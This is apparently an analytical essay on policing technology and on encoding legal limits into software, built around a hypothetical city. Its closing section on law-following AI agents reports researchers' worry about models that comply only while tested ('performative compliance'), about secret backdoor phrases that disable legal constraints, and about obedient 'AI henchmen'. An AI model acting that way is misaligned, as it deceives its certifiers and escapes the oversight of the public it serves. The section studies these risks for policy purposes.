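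Pilots can avoid most of this exposure by keeping the camera on the horizon until the drone reaches the scene. Montgomery County Police Department's *Drone as First Responder (DFR) Program* says that its pilots do this, then tilt the camera down and start recording. CBS News reports that Denver's pilots also keep the camera on the horizon, and UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista’s Drone Program* says that Chula Vista now forbids pointing it down except over a call. Software could enforce this by locking the camera on the horizon until the drone is within, say, 100 metres of the address.

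Limits on purpose are harder to enforce. *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (Axios, 2024) reports that the city's police say their drones only answer calls, but that WIRED could not match about one flight in ten to a call. It also reports that the force used drones early in the pandemic to broadcast health announcements to homeless encampments. *Drone as First Responder* (Maftah, 2026), a review of a draft policy for Berkeley, California, reports that San Francisco flew 78% of its drone missions for property crimes. Maftah advises Berkeley to reject the plan. If the council goes ahead, she wants a pilot that ends automatically after 12 months and is limited to violent crime, fires, and search and rescue.

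Forces also differ in how long they keep the footage. The Chula Vista Police Department stores it for up to a year unless it is evidence, while Berkeley's draft sets 60 days. People outside the police may also be able to see stored footage. McNabb (2024) reports that a California appeal court ruled that footage from emergency calls is not automatically exempt from public-records law. The ruling helps journalists check what the police film, but it could also lead to the release of footage of someone's garden.

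### Gunshot detection

ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses microphones around a neighbourhood to detect possible gunfire. Company staff review the sounds and alert the police, who may send a car even if nobody has called.

Officers responding to gunshot alerts usually find no evidence of a shooting. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* examined 940 alerts from June 2023. Police confirmed 122 as shootings, found 47 to be false, and could not tell for the other 771. Vasquez, writing for the public defenders' office Brooklyn Defenders, found nothing to confirm gunfire in 83% of New York's investigated alerts. In Chicago, police found no gun-related crime after 89% of alerts, according to a 2021 study cited by the University of Michigan (2026).

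An unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily false. In Gizmodo's *The NYPD’s Fancy Gunshot Detector Is Almost Completely Useless*, SoundThinking responds that people who fire guns leave quickly and often pick up the casings. *Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) found that police in the North Carolina city confirmed 23.7% of alerts that came from the sensors alone, but 67.2% of those that came with an emergency call. Part of that gap may exist because people are more likely to call about serious shootings.

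New York's contract did nothing to discourage false alerts. It required a score of 90%, calculated as the number of alerts divided by alerts plus missed shootings. With 90 alerts and 10 missed shootings, the company would score 90%. Another 100 alerts about fireworks would raise its score to 95%.

Gunshot detection alerts often bring police sooner, by about a minute and a half in New York and two minutes in Fayetteville. Piza's *The impact of gunshot detection technology on gun violence* found that police in Chicago and Kansas City recovered more guns in areas with sensors, but shootings did not fall and police did not solve a larger share of them. The faster response to alerts may have delayed help for other callers. Topper and Ferrazares (2024) estimate that ShotSpotter made Chicago's police 23% slower to dispatch officers to emergency calls.

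*Space-Time Association between Gunshot Detection Alerts, Calls for Service, and Police Enforcement* (2024) found that stops and arrests in Chicago clustered near gunshot detection alerts soon after they came in, much as they did near residents' reports of gunfire. The pattern was similar across racial groups in most comparisons. But the Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, which is fairly sympathetic to the technology, notes that sensors tend to be in areas with disproportionately large minority populations, so any extra stops will mostly happen there. Chicago's inspector general reported in 2021 that some officers had cited an area's frequent alerts as part of their reason for stopping someone.

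Port Ellery could send a car to look when a sensor reports gunfire. But without a caller or other evidence, the alert should not count as an emergency, trigger a drone launch or add to the grounds for a stop.

### TraceTogether and designs without a central record

In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, a phone app for tracing people exposed to Covid-19. Phones near each other exchanged temporary codes by Bluetooth and stored them for 25 days. If a user tested positive, the health ministry collected the phone's records and converted the codes into phone numbers. The minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, promised in June that the data would be used only for contact tracing.

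On 4 January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents had joined TraceTogether, another minister told Parliament that police could obtain its data for criminal investigations. This function creep required no new power or change to the app, because the Criminal Procedure Code already let police demand any data. They had used the Code to get TraceTogether records in a murder case. Balakrishnan said he had not been thinking of the Code when he made his promise.

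In February, Parliament restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. The law made misuse punishable by up to two years in prison and required the government to delete the data when the programme ended. It gave residents more protection than they had in January, but less than the minister had promised.

Apple and Google released a different design in May 2020. Each phone creates random codes, which change every 10 to 20 minutes, and stores the codes it receives from other phones. A user who tests positive can upload her phone's codes. Every other phone then downloads the uploaded codes and compares them with those it has stored. Because the matching happens on the phones, no server has a record of who met whom that police could demand, though they could still seize a phone.

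The design also prevents health officials from seeing clusters or ringing the people at risk. It was still useful. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app*, estimated that the version in England and Wales prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections by the end of 2020.

Germany's official app also used this design, but many restaurants used Luca, a private check-in app that stored encrypted records of visits centrally. In late 2021, police in Mainz investigating a man's death obtained the details of 21 visitors through the local health office, even though the law allowed the data to be used only for tracing infections.

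Port Ellery's council can't override national laws that let police demand records, so its dispatcher should create as few records as possible. It can show a phone's location on the call handler's screen and discard the location when the incident ends. The audit log needs to record who looked up the location and why, but not where the phone was.

### An emergency clause for Port Ellery

The clause for the dispatcher could read:

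1. A call handler may declare an emergency for one call if she believes that someone faces an immediate risk of death or serious injury. The city's head of emergency planning may declare one for an area on the same grounds. The dispatcher may suggest a declaration but may not make, widen or renew one.
2. A declaration opens four powers: flying a drone at the scene, viewing live street cameras, finding the phone and known addresses of a person at risk, and searching the past day's movements of one vehicle that may be carrying that person. It does not permit face matching or change any limit on police stops.
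3. The declaration must name the place, and the person or vehicle where there is one.
4. A declaration for one call lapses when the incident ends, or after two hours if that is sooner. One for an area lapses after 12 hours. A second official may renew either of them once. After that only the council may renew it, and after a week renewal needs 60% of the votes.
5. Drones may record only at the scene. The city deletes recordings after seven days unless they are evidence about the emergency itself, and may not use them for anything else.
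6. By the next working day, a reviewer outside the police and the control room receives the log of each declaration and its reasons.

Suppose a mother calls at 5 p.m. because her seven-year-old son has not come home from school. The call handler declares an emergency covering the boy and the streets around the school, and the dispatcher launches a drone. Two drones helped Los Angeles police find a missing five-year-old in under five minutes, according to Skydio's *Los Angeles Police Department's DFR pilot program delivers strong results*. Muir and O'Connell imagine a similar case in which an officer's search produces a full profile of a missing boy. Under the clause, the search would return only his addresses. At 7 p.m. a second official must review the search and may well renew it.

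The clause could also slow the search down. If a witness saw a white van but not its number plate, the police would need a judge's approval to search the movements of every white van in the city. Getting it might take an hour, and councillors should know this when they vote for the clause.

The draft has two mistakes that would matter in a flood. Rescuers need to know which streets still have people in them, but the clause only lets them locate phones one person at a time. The council could add a fifth power, to count the phones in each street without identifying their numbers or owners. Councillors also need to be able to vote by phone on renewing the powers, because a flood can last for days and they may be unable to reach the town hall. Once the water has gone down and everyone is safe, the police may want to keep the drones up to deter looters. The clause would not allow this, because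 looting empty shops puts nobody at immediate risk of death or serious injury.

A protest is the hardest test of the clause. Suppose 3,000 people are marching peacefully when about 20 of them start throwing bottles and set fire to a car with a man trapped inside. Maftah wants a complete ban on drones at assemblies, because police departments have described the surveillance of protests as "public safety". Her ban would protect the marchers, but it would also prevent the fire crew from seeing which streets are clear. The clause allows a drone over the burning car until the man is safe, and the council could add a rule that drones at protests may show live video but not record it.

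Without a recording, the police might not identify whoever started the fire. The council should accept that risk, since any recording of the 20 would include marchers around them, and detectives can still use witnesses and ordinary warrants. If the police chief then asks to keep the drone overhead in case the violence starts again, the head of emergency planning should refuse until someone is in danger.

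## Turning a legal standard into a rule a machine can check

Software can enforce only part of Port Ellery's emergency clause. A declaration for one call lapses after two hours, which can be enforced with a timer. But the call handler may make the declaration only if she believes that someone faces an immediate risk of death or serious injury, and software can't confirm what she believes or whether she is right. Before the council relies on a rule, it needs to know which parts the software will enforce.

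### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit looks like the easiest kind of law to automate, because both the limit and the car's speed are numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013) by asking 52 programmers to each write a program that issued speeding tickets. The programmers had two weeks and worked from the same record of a Toyota Prius's speed during a commute, along with a list of the speed limits on the route. They were students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

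The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent, which Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes as tolerating minor infractions. A third group worked from a detailed written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had reviewed.

The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every speed reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) adds that a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets in an hour, on a route that never had more than two police cars and often had none. The written specification reduced the differences within the third group but did not remove them.

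In an invented example, a car crosses a 30 mph zone, and its computer records the speed once a second: 29, 31, 32, 31, 30, 29, 31, 37, 36, 29.

| How the programmer interprets the law | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 30 is an offence | 6 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 30 is one offence | 2 |
| Each unbroken stretch more than 5 mph over the limit is one offence | 1 |
| Each unbroken stretch more than 10 mph over the limit is one offence | 0 |

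Under the first interpretation, recording the speed twice a second would roughly double the number of tickets, even though the driver had done nothing different. Legislators expected an officer with a speed gun to enforce the limit, so they had no reason to specify how many offences a driver commits by speeding for ten seconds. Some tolerance is also hard to avoid. In the experiment, hills pushed the Prius over the limit even when its cruise control was set to exactly the limit.

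The researchers later asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who said she would if she could write in a secret exemption for herself.

Each program applied its programmer's interpretation the same way every time, so a city that bought one would see no sign that another programmer's version might have issued 500 more tickets or none. According to Robohub, the researchers warned against leaving such details to outside contractors and wanted someone with rule-making authority to decide them. In Port Ellery, a contractor who chose the tolerance would decide how many people the police act on. If that number grew as a result, it would be authority expansion, even though the contractor had only tried to implement the law.

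The programmers had no legal training, but legal training doesn't solve the whole problem. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) had legally trained people convert the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. Checking the code by hand and with software made their versions more alike, but some questions about what the Act meant still needed a legal answer.

A language model can now write a ticketing program in minutes, but it has to make the same choices unless someone has already made them. Its speed does make the experiment easy to repeat. Port Ellery could have several models and a few people encode each clause separately, run all the programs on the same month of data, and list the cases where their results differ. The council would then decide those cases. Agreement would be weaker evidence that a clause is clear, because models trained on similar text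 may share a mistaken assumption.

### When the law gives no number

Some numerical rules depend on facts that no sensor measures directly. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) examines a European rule for lorry drivers, who may drive for nine hours a day, or ten hours on up to two days a week. Software has to infer driving time from data such as the vehicle's speed or whether the driver has inserted his card. If a driver starts a ten-hour shift on Sunday evening and finishes on Monday, the programmer must also decide which week the extension counts towards.

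Many other traffic rules give no number. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of research on self-driving cars, describes two ways to supply one. Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues worked with legal experts on the German duty to keep a "sufficient distance", using court decisions and a German rule of thumb that a driver should leave half the speedometer reading in metres (50 metres at 100 km/h). Yu and colleagues instead analysed hundreds of real lane changes to find how far a car usually has to move sideways before it interferes with another.

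Copying ordinary behaviour makes some sense for traffic, because courts also judge drivers partly by what other drivers do. It would be a bad way to define limits on the police, because the police themselves would supply the data. If Port Ellery defined reasonable grounds for a stop by what New York's officers usually accepted in 2011, "furtive movements" would qualify.

Court decisions are a better source, but as with probable cause, they may not contain a number either. A programmer who must produce one anyway will make it up. Intent is even harder to encode, and according to Robohub the speeding researchers doubted that anyone could automate laws that depend on how blameworthy a person was. Instead of inventing a number, the programmer can accept that software can enforce only some clauses and leave the rest to people.

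### Europe's ban on live facial recognition

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act shows how such a division might work. With three exceptions, it bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification, which in practice is mainly live facial recognition, in public places. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or images of child abuse, but it did not change the rules for police cameras. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version, shows the current wording.

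Suppose Port Ellery is in an EU country and a nine-year-old girl has gone missing. The police want to use the cameras at two railway stations to search for her face.

A programmer first has to know whether the AI Act's ban on real-time biometric identification covers a given use. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that live systems capture and compare faces as people pass, whereas "post" systems search recordings afterwards. The Act counts a short delay as live, so that police can't avoid the ban by waiting a moment, but it doesn't say how long the delay can be. The programmer's choice of cutoff matters a great deal, because looser rules apply to recordings. One sensible test would be whether the person could still be nearby.

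The police then need a permitted purpose. The Act allows live identification only as far as it is strictly necessary for one of these:

1. Searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
2. Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable.
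3. Finding or identifying someone suspected of a crime on a list in the Act's Annex II, if the country's maximum sentence for it is at least four years.

National law must also have authorised the use, and a country may allow all, some or none of these purposes. The list of offences includes murder and armed robbery but not ordinary burglary. Software can check an offence against the list and look up the sentence, but it can't determine whether the suspicion is well founded or a threat is imminent.

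"Strictly necessary" is even harder to check, because it depends on whether officers with photographs would have found the girl just as quickly, which no camera can record. Recital 33 of the Act, in SpringLex's copy, describes the exceptions as cases where the public interest outweighs the risks, so legislators have already weighed the two in general, but someone still has to weigh them for this search. That person must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without the cameras, and do the same for the effects on the rights of everyone the cameras scan.

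The limits on time, place and person are much easier to enforce in software. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the individual they are targeting. If a judge authorises a search for the girl at two stations from 4 p.m. to 10 p.m., the software can block a scan at a third station, a scan at 11 p.m. or the loading of anyone else's photograph. It can do this every time, however much pressure the officers are under, but it can't determine whether one station or three hours would have been enough.

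Even these checks test only the records, which can be wrong. Hartzog and colleagues describe a robotic car that slides through a stop sign on snow but records a stop because its wheels weren't turning. Similarly, if workers move a camera to another street without updating the database, the software will approve scanning in the wrong place. Port Ellery would need someone to visit the cameras periodically to confirm their locations.

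Each use also needs prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an urgent case, the police may start without authorisation if they request it without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete all the data, results and outputs.

A programmer could easily get this procedure wrong because the 24-hour deadline applies to the police request, and Article 5 sets no deadline for the judge's answer. Software that followed the wording literally would let the cameras run for days after an officer filed the form. Stopping the cameras after 24 hours without approval would be safer, but it might end a lawful search for the girl. National rules may settle the point, and if they don't, the city should. Deletion is also incomplete, because officers will remember the address an alert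 sent them to even after the software erases the alert.

Before using the system, the police must register it in an EU database and complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which examines whom the system could harm and how. In an urgent case, they may register it late, but Article 5 makes no such exception for the assessment. A force that hasn't done one when the girl disappears can't use the system first and file the assessment the next day.

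*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the July amendment postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, until December 2027. Article 5, which requires the assessment, already applies, but Article 27, which sets out how to do it, is among the postponed duties. A force might argue that it can wait, though a cautious one would do the assessment now. The force's lawyers should settle this before a programmer enters a start date.

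Finally, nobody may use the system's output as the sole basis for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person. Software could refuse to log an arrest until the officer enters a second reason, but the officer could enter "matched description" after looking only at the alert. Hartzog and colleagues warn of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect a fault. The term "adverse legal effect" is also unclear. An arrest surely counts, but lawyers could dispute whether the questioning Shaun Thompson faced after a false match does.

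Most of the clauses turn out to need a combination of checks, records and judgement:

| Clause | Software can check | Software can only record | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | The offence is on the list and carries a long enough sentence | Why the police suspect this person or fear this threat | Whether the suspicion is well founded and the threat imminent |
| Strict necessity | Nothing | What else the police tried or considered | Whether something less intrusive would have worked |
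| Time, place and person | Cameras, hours and watchlist match the authorisation | Why the police asked for those limits | Whether narrower limits would have been enough |
| Prior authorisation | The right authority has approved this use and the approval hasn't expired | The evidence the police presented | Whether the use is necessary and proportionate |
| Urgent start | The request arrived within 24 hours; scanning stopped after a refusal | Why the police couldn't wait | Whether the case was urgent, and whether they delayed unduly |
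| Impact assessment | A signed assessment exists and predates the use | Its contents | Whether it deals with the real risks |
| Adverse decisions | The officer has entered a second reason | What the reason was | Whether the officer relied on it |

Port Ellery can treat each column differently. The system should not run if a check fails, and it should stop if a reason is missing. An auditor should later compare a sample of the reasons with the case files. Where the clause needs judgement, the system should wait for a named person's decision, except when the law allows an urgent start.

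Recorded reasons lose their value when officers copy them. If 45 of 50 requests contain the same paragraph about why nothing less intrusive would work, the police probably didn't consider the alternatives in most of those cases. Software can find the repeated paragraph and alert the auditor, but it can't tell whether a paragraph written for a single request is true.

Giving a clause a score doesn't move it out of the last column. Suppose a system estimates a 70% chance that a missing child is in danger and treats anything above 50% as making the cameras necessary. The estimate doesn't establish necessity, because a child may be in great danger and still be easy to find without scanning every passenger. The European Commission published guidelines on Article 5 in February 2025, but they aren't binding, and Bundesnetzagentur notes that the prohibitions require an assessment of each case. An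 engineer can use the guidelines to write better questions for the judge, but not to set a threshold that replaces the judge's decision.

### Predicting who will offend

Article 5 also bans AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely" on profiling or personality traits. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour. The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

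Port Ellery's patrol planner falls outside this wording as long as it forecasts crime on streets. A tool that scores individuals, as Durham's did for people under arrest, would need closer review if a police force in the EU used it. Software can check whether a tool scores people and which data it uses, and can record the facts officers enter about a case. A person has to judge whether those facts are objective and directly linked to a crime, and whether the score supports the officer's assessment or has replaced it.

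The word "solely" is the weak point in the ban. Suppose a tool uses a man's age, address and past police contacts to estimate a 71% risk that he will offend. If the ban applied only when every input was part of a profile, the supplier could avoid it by adding one fact about a recent burglary.

An auditor can test for this by running the tool with and without the added fact. If the score moves from 71% to 71.2%, it still rests almost entirely on the profile. If it moves from 20% to 71%, the added fact matters, though someone must still check that it is true. The law doesn't specify how large the change must be, and a large change would not prove that the use is lawful. But the test does show when the added fact is there only for appearance.

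### The British route

British legislation has no list of permitted purposes, so courts have had to decide whether the police's own rules are clear enough. In the *Bridges* case, the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges objected to South Wales Police scanning his face in Cardiff, on a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. The force lost in the Court of Appeal in 2020, mainly because its criteria were too vague. Its watchlist, for example, could include people of possible intelligence interest, which could mean almost anyone officers wanted to know about.

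The court also found that the force's data protection assessment was deficient and that it had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the court rejected the argument that the two deployments were disproportionate. It accepted that police could fix the lack of criteria by writing clearer policies of their own, which left them free to continue once they had done so.

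The Metropolitan Police's policy, which the High Court upheld this year in Thompson and Carlo's case, supplies such rules. Some are easier for software to check than Europe's. A program can rank the hexagons on the force's map by recorded crime and confirm that a camera is in one of the top quarter. It can't check "operational experience" this way, even under the court's narrower interpretation of the phrase.

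The hexagon rule also shows that a rule can be easy to check and still give people little protection. Because the rule selects the top quarter of hexagons, about 100 would qualify in a local area with 400, even if crime fell by 90% in every one. Extra patrols can also help a hexagon qualify if the offences they discover count towards its score. An absolute threshold, such as 20 robberies reported by victims in the past year, would be just as easy to check and would allow fewer cameras as crime fell.

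The two systems also differ in who makes the judgements that software can't. In London a senior police officer normally authorises a deployment, while European law requires a judge or an independent authority to authorise it. An officer knows the area and can decide faster, but works for the force that wants the arrests. London's police can also look for people wanted by the courts for offences that aren't on the European list. A European force copying the Croydon trial would have to justify each use and limit it to specific targets.

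British law is still unsettled. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025. Until Parliament passes one, police forces rely on their general powers, data protection and equality law, and their own policies. London's police are about to install more fixed cameras under a policy that deals mainly with mobile ones.

That gap affects what software can enforce. A deployment from a van ends when the van drives away, but a fixed camera runs until someone turns it off. If the rules for a fixed camera give no end time, the software can't check whether the camera should still be running. Port Ellery should therefore require every authorisation to state an end time, including those for fixed cameras.

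## What correct rules still cannot secure

Even if Port Ellery's software applies every clause exactly as the council meant it, the police could still stop people who have done nothing suspicious, because many clauses test facts about a person, and other software may supply those facts.

### When software supplies the suspicion

An Associated Press investigation, reported in PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025), found that the US Border Patrol uses cameras across the country to record number plates and an algorithm to flag vehicles based on where they came from, where they were going and which route they took. Agents can ask local police to stop a flagged car. The Latin Times reports that police call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops, and that the official reason is often speeding, a minor equipment fault or window tint.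 Some of the stops have led to searches and arrests.

A driver's route can be a fair reason for suspicion. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a Border Patrol stop in Arizona that rested on a series of individually innocent facts, including the driver's choice of a back road that smugglers used to avoid a checkpoint. The agent in that case could list his facts for the judges to weigh, but an officer who receives only a flag from an AI system does not know the facts behind it.

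That conclusion may be weak even when the software is good. Suppose Port Ellery's plate readers track 200,000 drivers, 20 of whom are carrying drugs. Software that catches 90% of the smugglers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would flag 18 smugglers and about 2,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in 100 flagged drivers would have drugs, though the supplier could truthfully advertise the software as 99% accurate. If the supplier adjusted a setting so that the software wrongly flagged 2%, another 2,000 innocent drivers would be flagged. A program that checked only whether each stop had a flag behind it would approve stopping all of them.

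Laperruque (2026) argues in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* that AI is starting to replace evidence and human review in policing. One of his examples is ELITE, a tool the software company Palantir made for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It compiles files on people the agency might deport, maps where they live, and gives each address a confidence score. An ICE officer testified in an Oregon case that an ELITE lead was the basis for a raid, and that he didn't know what evidence the system's recommendations came from. If Port Ellery's software required him to enter his reasons, the score is all he could truthfully enter.

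Laperruque also cites Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. Thompson said ICE officials had told him that a match from the agency's face-scanning app was "definitive", and that an officer could ignore a birth certificate showing American citizenship if the app's result contradicted it. This is an opponent's account, but if it is accurate, ICE allows officers to trust the app over better evidence.

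In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a wrongful-arrest suit over a face match. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, whom he accuses of relying on the face match alone. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on nothing more than "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established rights. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether Osorio's account is true.

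The rule that should have protected Osorio was already clear. His complaint says that the Florence police's own policy treats a face match only as a lead. Under the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy, a match does not establish probable cause. The warrant didn't protect him either, because a judge relies on what the officer writes. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that the judge would have refused the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

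Similarly, the ACLU of Ohio says that police in a Cleveland murder case hid their use of face recognition from the judge when they applied to search the home of a suspect named Tolbert. The trial judge later excluded the evidence police found there, and prosecutors appealed.

Defence lawyers can expose a weak facial recognition match only if they know about it. Laperruque quotes a Chicago police training presentation that told officers, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence", meaning evidence that helps the accused. In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors must disclose any use of facial recognition in a criminal investigation, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). The state must also explain how it used the technology to prosecute the defendant, according to Lesley's *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (2026).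 The ruling applies only in New Jersey.

Courts usually act after the harm. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, and Laperruque describes three people who each spent months in jail. Meredith's reasoning also applies only to matches with no other supporting evidence. A detective could show the matched photograph to a witness and count her identification as that evidence. But the software chose the photograph because the man in it looks like the culprit, so even a careful witness may mistakenly identify him.

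Courts can do less about the Border Patrol's stops. Under *Whren*, if an officer gives window tint as his reason, his real motive is irrelevant to whether the stop was lawful. A driver released with a warning also has no trial at which a lawyer could ask about that motive. Laperruque reports that the true reason for several such stops emerged only from drivers' inquiries and court proceedings. Lawyers call it parallel construction when police act on one source of information and present another.

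Politicians responded after the press uncovered the programme. A letter from Senator Markey's office describes pretextual stops by local officers acting on the agency's behalf, and OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that the letter asked the agency for details. Congress could ban the practice or refuse to fund it, but a senator's letter cannot.

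### Laws written for partial enforcement

A system that enforces a law exactly as written can still treat people more harshly than legislators intended, because legislators expected the police to miss or ignore most minor offences. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report on a meeting of more than 40 legal scholars and computer scientists in Cambridge. They note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, and that complete automated monitoring could lead to the enforcement of rules that officials have rarely applied. The 500 tickets an hour in the speed-limit experiment are an extreme case of such enforcement.

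Penalties are the clearest example of the problem. Suppose the fine for speeding is £100 and the police catch one offence in 100. A driver who briefly exceeds the limit 20 times a month will pay £20 a month on average. If cameras catch every offence, she will pay £2,000 for the same driving. To leave her no worse off, legislators would have to cut the fine to £1. Unless they do, buying the cameras will make the average punishment a hundred times heavier without a vote.

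Perfect enforcement can also defeat a more important purpose. When a man calls Port Ellery's emergency line because his friend has overdosed, he may reveal that they both had illegal drugs. A human call handler would probably ignore the drugs and send an ambulance. If an AI dispatcher reported every offence it heard about, people would learn not to call. Most American states have passed laws protecting such callers from prosecution for drug possession, but no legislature can foresee every case in which people would want an official to overlook an offence.

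Several American states had recently legalised same-sex marriage or cannabis when the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike wrote the essay *We Should All Have Something to Hide* in 2013. He argued more broadly that few people would have known they wanted these changes if the police had caught everyone who broke the earlier laws against gay sex and cannabis.

But the discretion that lets an officer be lenient also lets him be unfair. If nearly every driver breaks some rule each week, the police can lawfully stop nearly anyone they choose, which is why minor equipment faults are useful for "whisper" stops. A speed camera can't excuse an officer's friends or pick out Black drivers, but people still choose where to put it. ProPublica reported in 2022 that Chicago's cameras had ticketed households in mostly Black and Hispanic postcodes at about twice the rate of those in white areas. Automation had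 moved the discretion from the officer to the people who planned the streets and placed the cameras. That is some improvement, since an auditor can inspect a map of cameras more easily than an officer's motives.

Legislators can reduce both problems by changing the offence. Since 2021, Virginia has barred police from stopping a driver just for tinted windows or certain other minor faults, which removes the pretext but keeps the safety rule. Legislators can also lower a fine before cameras enforce it. Port Ellery's council can't rewrite national law, but it can decide publicly which offences its dispatcher should never pass on to the police. Otherwise a supplier's engineers would make that decision when they trained the system.

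### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

So far, somebody had to think of every safeguard in Port Ellery's specification beforehand. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general safeguard for AI agents that can do most computer-based work. Developers would design them to obey a broad set of existing laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law, and to refuse any order that would break those laws.

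The proposal has three parts:

1. The law today places duties on people and organisations, so strictly speaking an AI agent can't break it. Legislators would make agents "legal actors", which have legal duties but need not have any rights.
2. Developers would train agents to meet those duties. They wouldn't translate each law into code, because language models can already read and reason about legal texts.
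3. Government bodies would have to show that their agents obey the law before using them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress make this a condition of funding, with a specified test.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan have no firm view on whether private companies should have to use law-following agents, but they insist on it for surveillance, investigation, prosecution, policing and prisons. A police officer who receives an illegal order may refuse it because of conscience, the risk of prison or the damage to his reputation. An agent trained only to be loyal has none of these reasons to refuse. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call such agents "AI henchmen", and imagine the tax authority using them to single out a president's opponents for audits without leaving any record of a decision to do so.

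If Port Ellery's police chief wanted to track 500 protest organisers today, he would need dozens of officers, any of whom could refuse or call a journalist. With obedient AI agents, he could do it alone. Agents that refused such an order would restore some of the protection the city loses when it replaces those officers.

Lawsuits are a weaker check on government AI agents than on companies' agents. Victims can sue a company whose agent breaks the law, but officials have immunity from many such claims, and public funds often pay the damages when a claim succeeds. The workshop's participants disagreed about whether liability would be enough to control private companies, but few disputed that it would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

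In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues that existing law could accommodate AI agents with duties, since Spanish investment funds can already be sued or fined without being legal persons. She mainly doubts whether developers can make agents obey. In some experiments, language models have behaved better because they recognised that researchers were testing them. A police AI agent might likewise refuse unlawful orders during certification and carry them out afterwards, which she calls "performative compliance". She proposes tests to catch this, training that makes lawful conduct part of how the model describes itself, and monitoring and limits on its capabilities after deployment.

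O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise the same problem themselves, and also ask how anyone could rule out a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off an agent's legal constraints. Neither side has a solution. Until someone finds one, Port Ellery should keep the separate software that controls what its agents can access, and treat an agent's willingness to refuse as an extra safeguard.

Hernandez Delgado also objects that nobody has given a technical reason why AI should be easier to align with law than with moral values. That is true, but the case for law rests mainly on legitimacy. Elected legislatures make laws and courts settle disputes about them, whereas an AI company's staff would choose the moral values. She replies that laws can lag behind society and reflect the biases of dominant groups. But a police agent that followed its developer's moral views instead would give a private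 company a say in how the city uses force, which seems worse.

Hernandez Delgado's third objection is that an agent can follow the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. For example, if a rule forbids drones to record video at protests, an agent could comply by taking a photograph every second. To see the problem, the agent would have to work out what the rule is for, and she argues that this brings back all the disputes about values that the proposal was meant to avoid. The workshop's participants met the same difficulty when they asked whether an agent should interpret laws by their text or by their purpose.

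The objection is partly right, because judges also interpret purposes and often disagree. But a court can settle a legal dispute with a ruling that everyone must follow, while a moral dispute may go on indefinitely. Once a court had ruled on the photographs, the rule against recording would have a settled meaning, though the ruling might come long after the protest.

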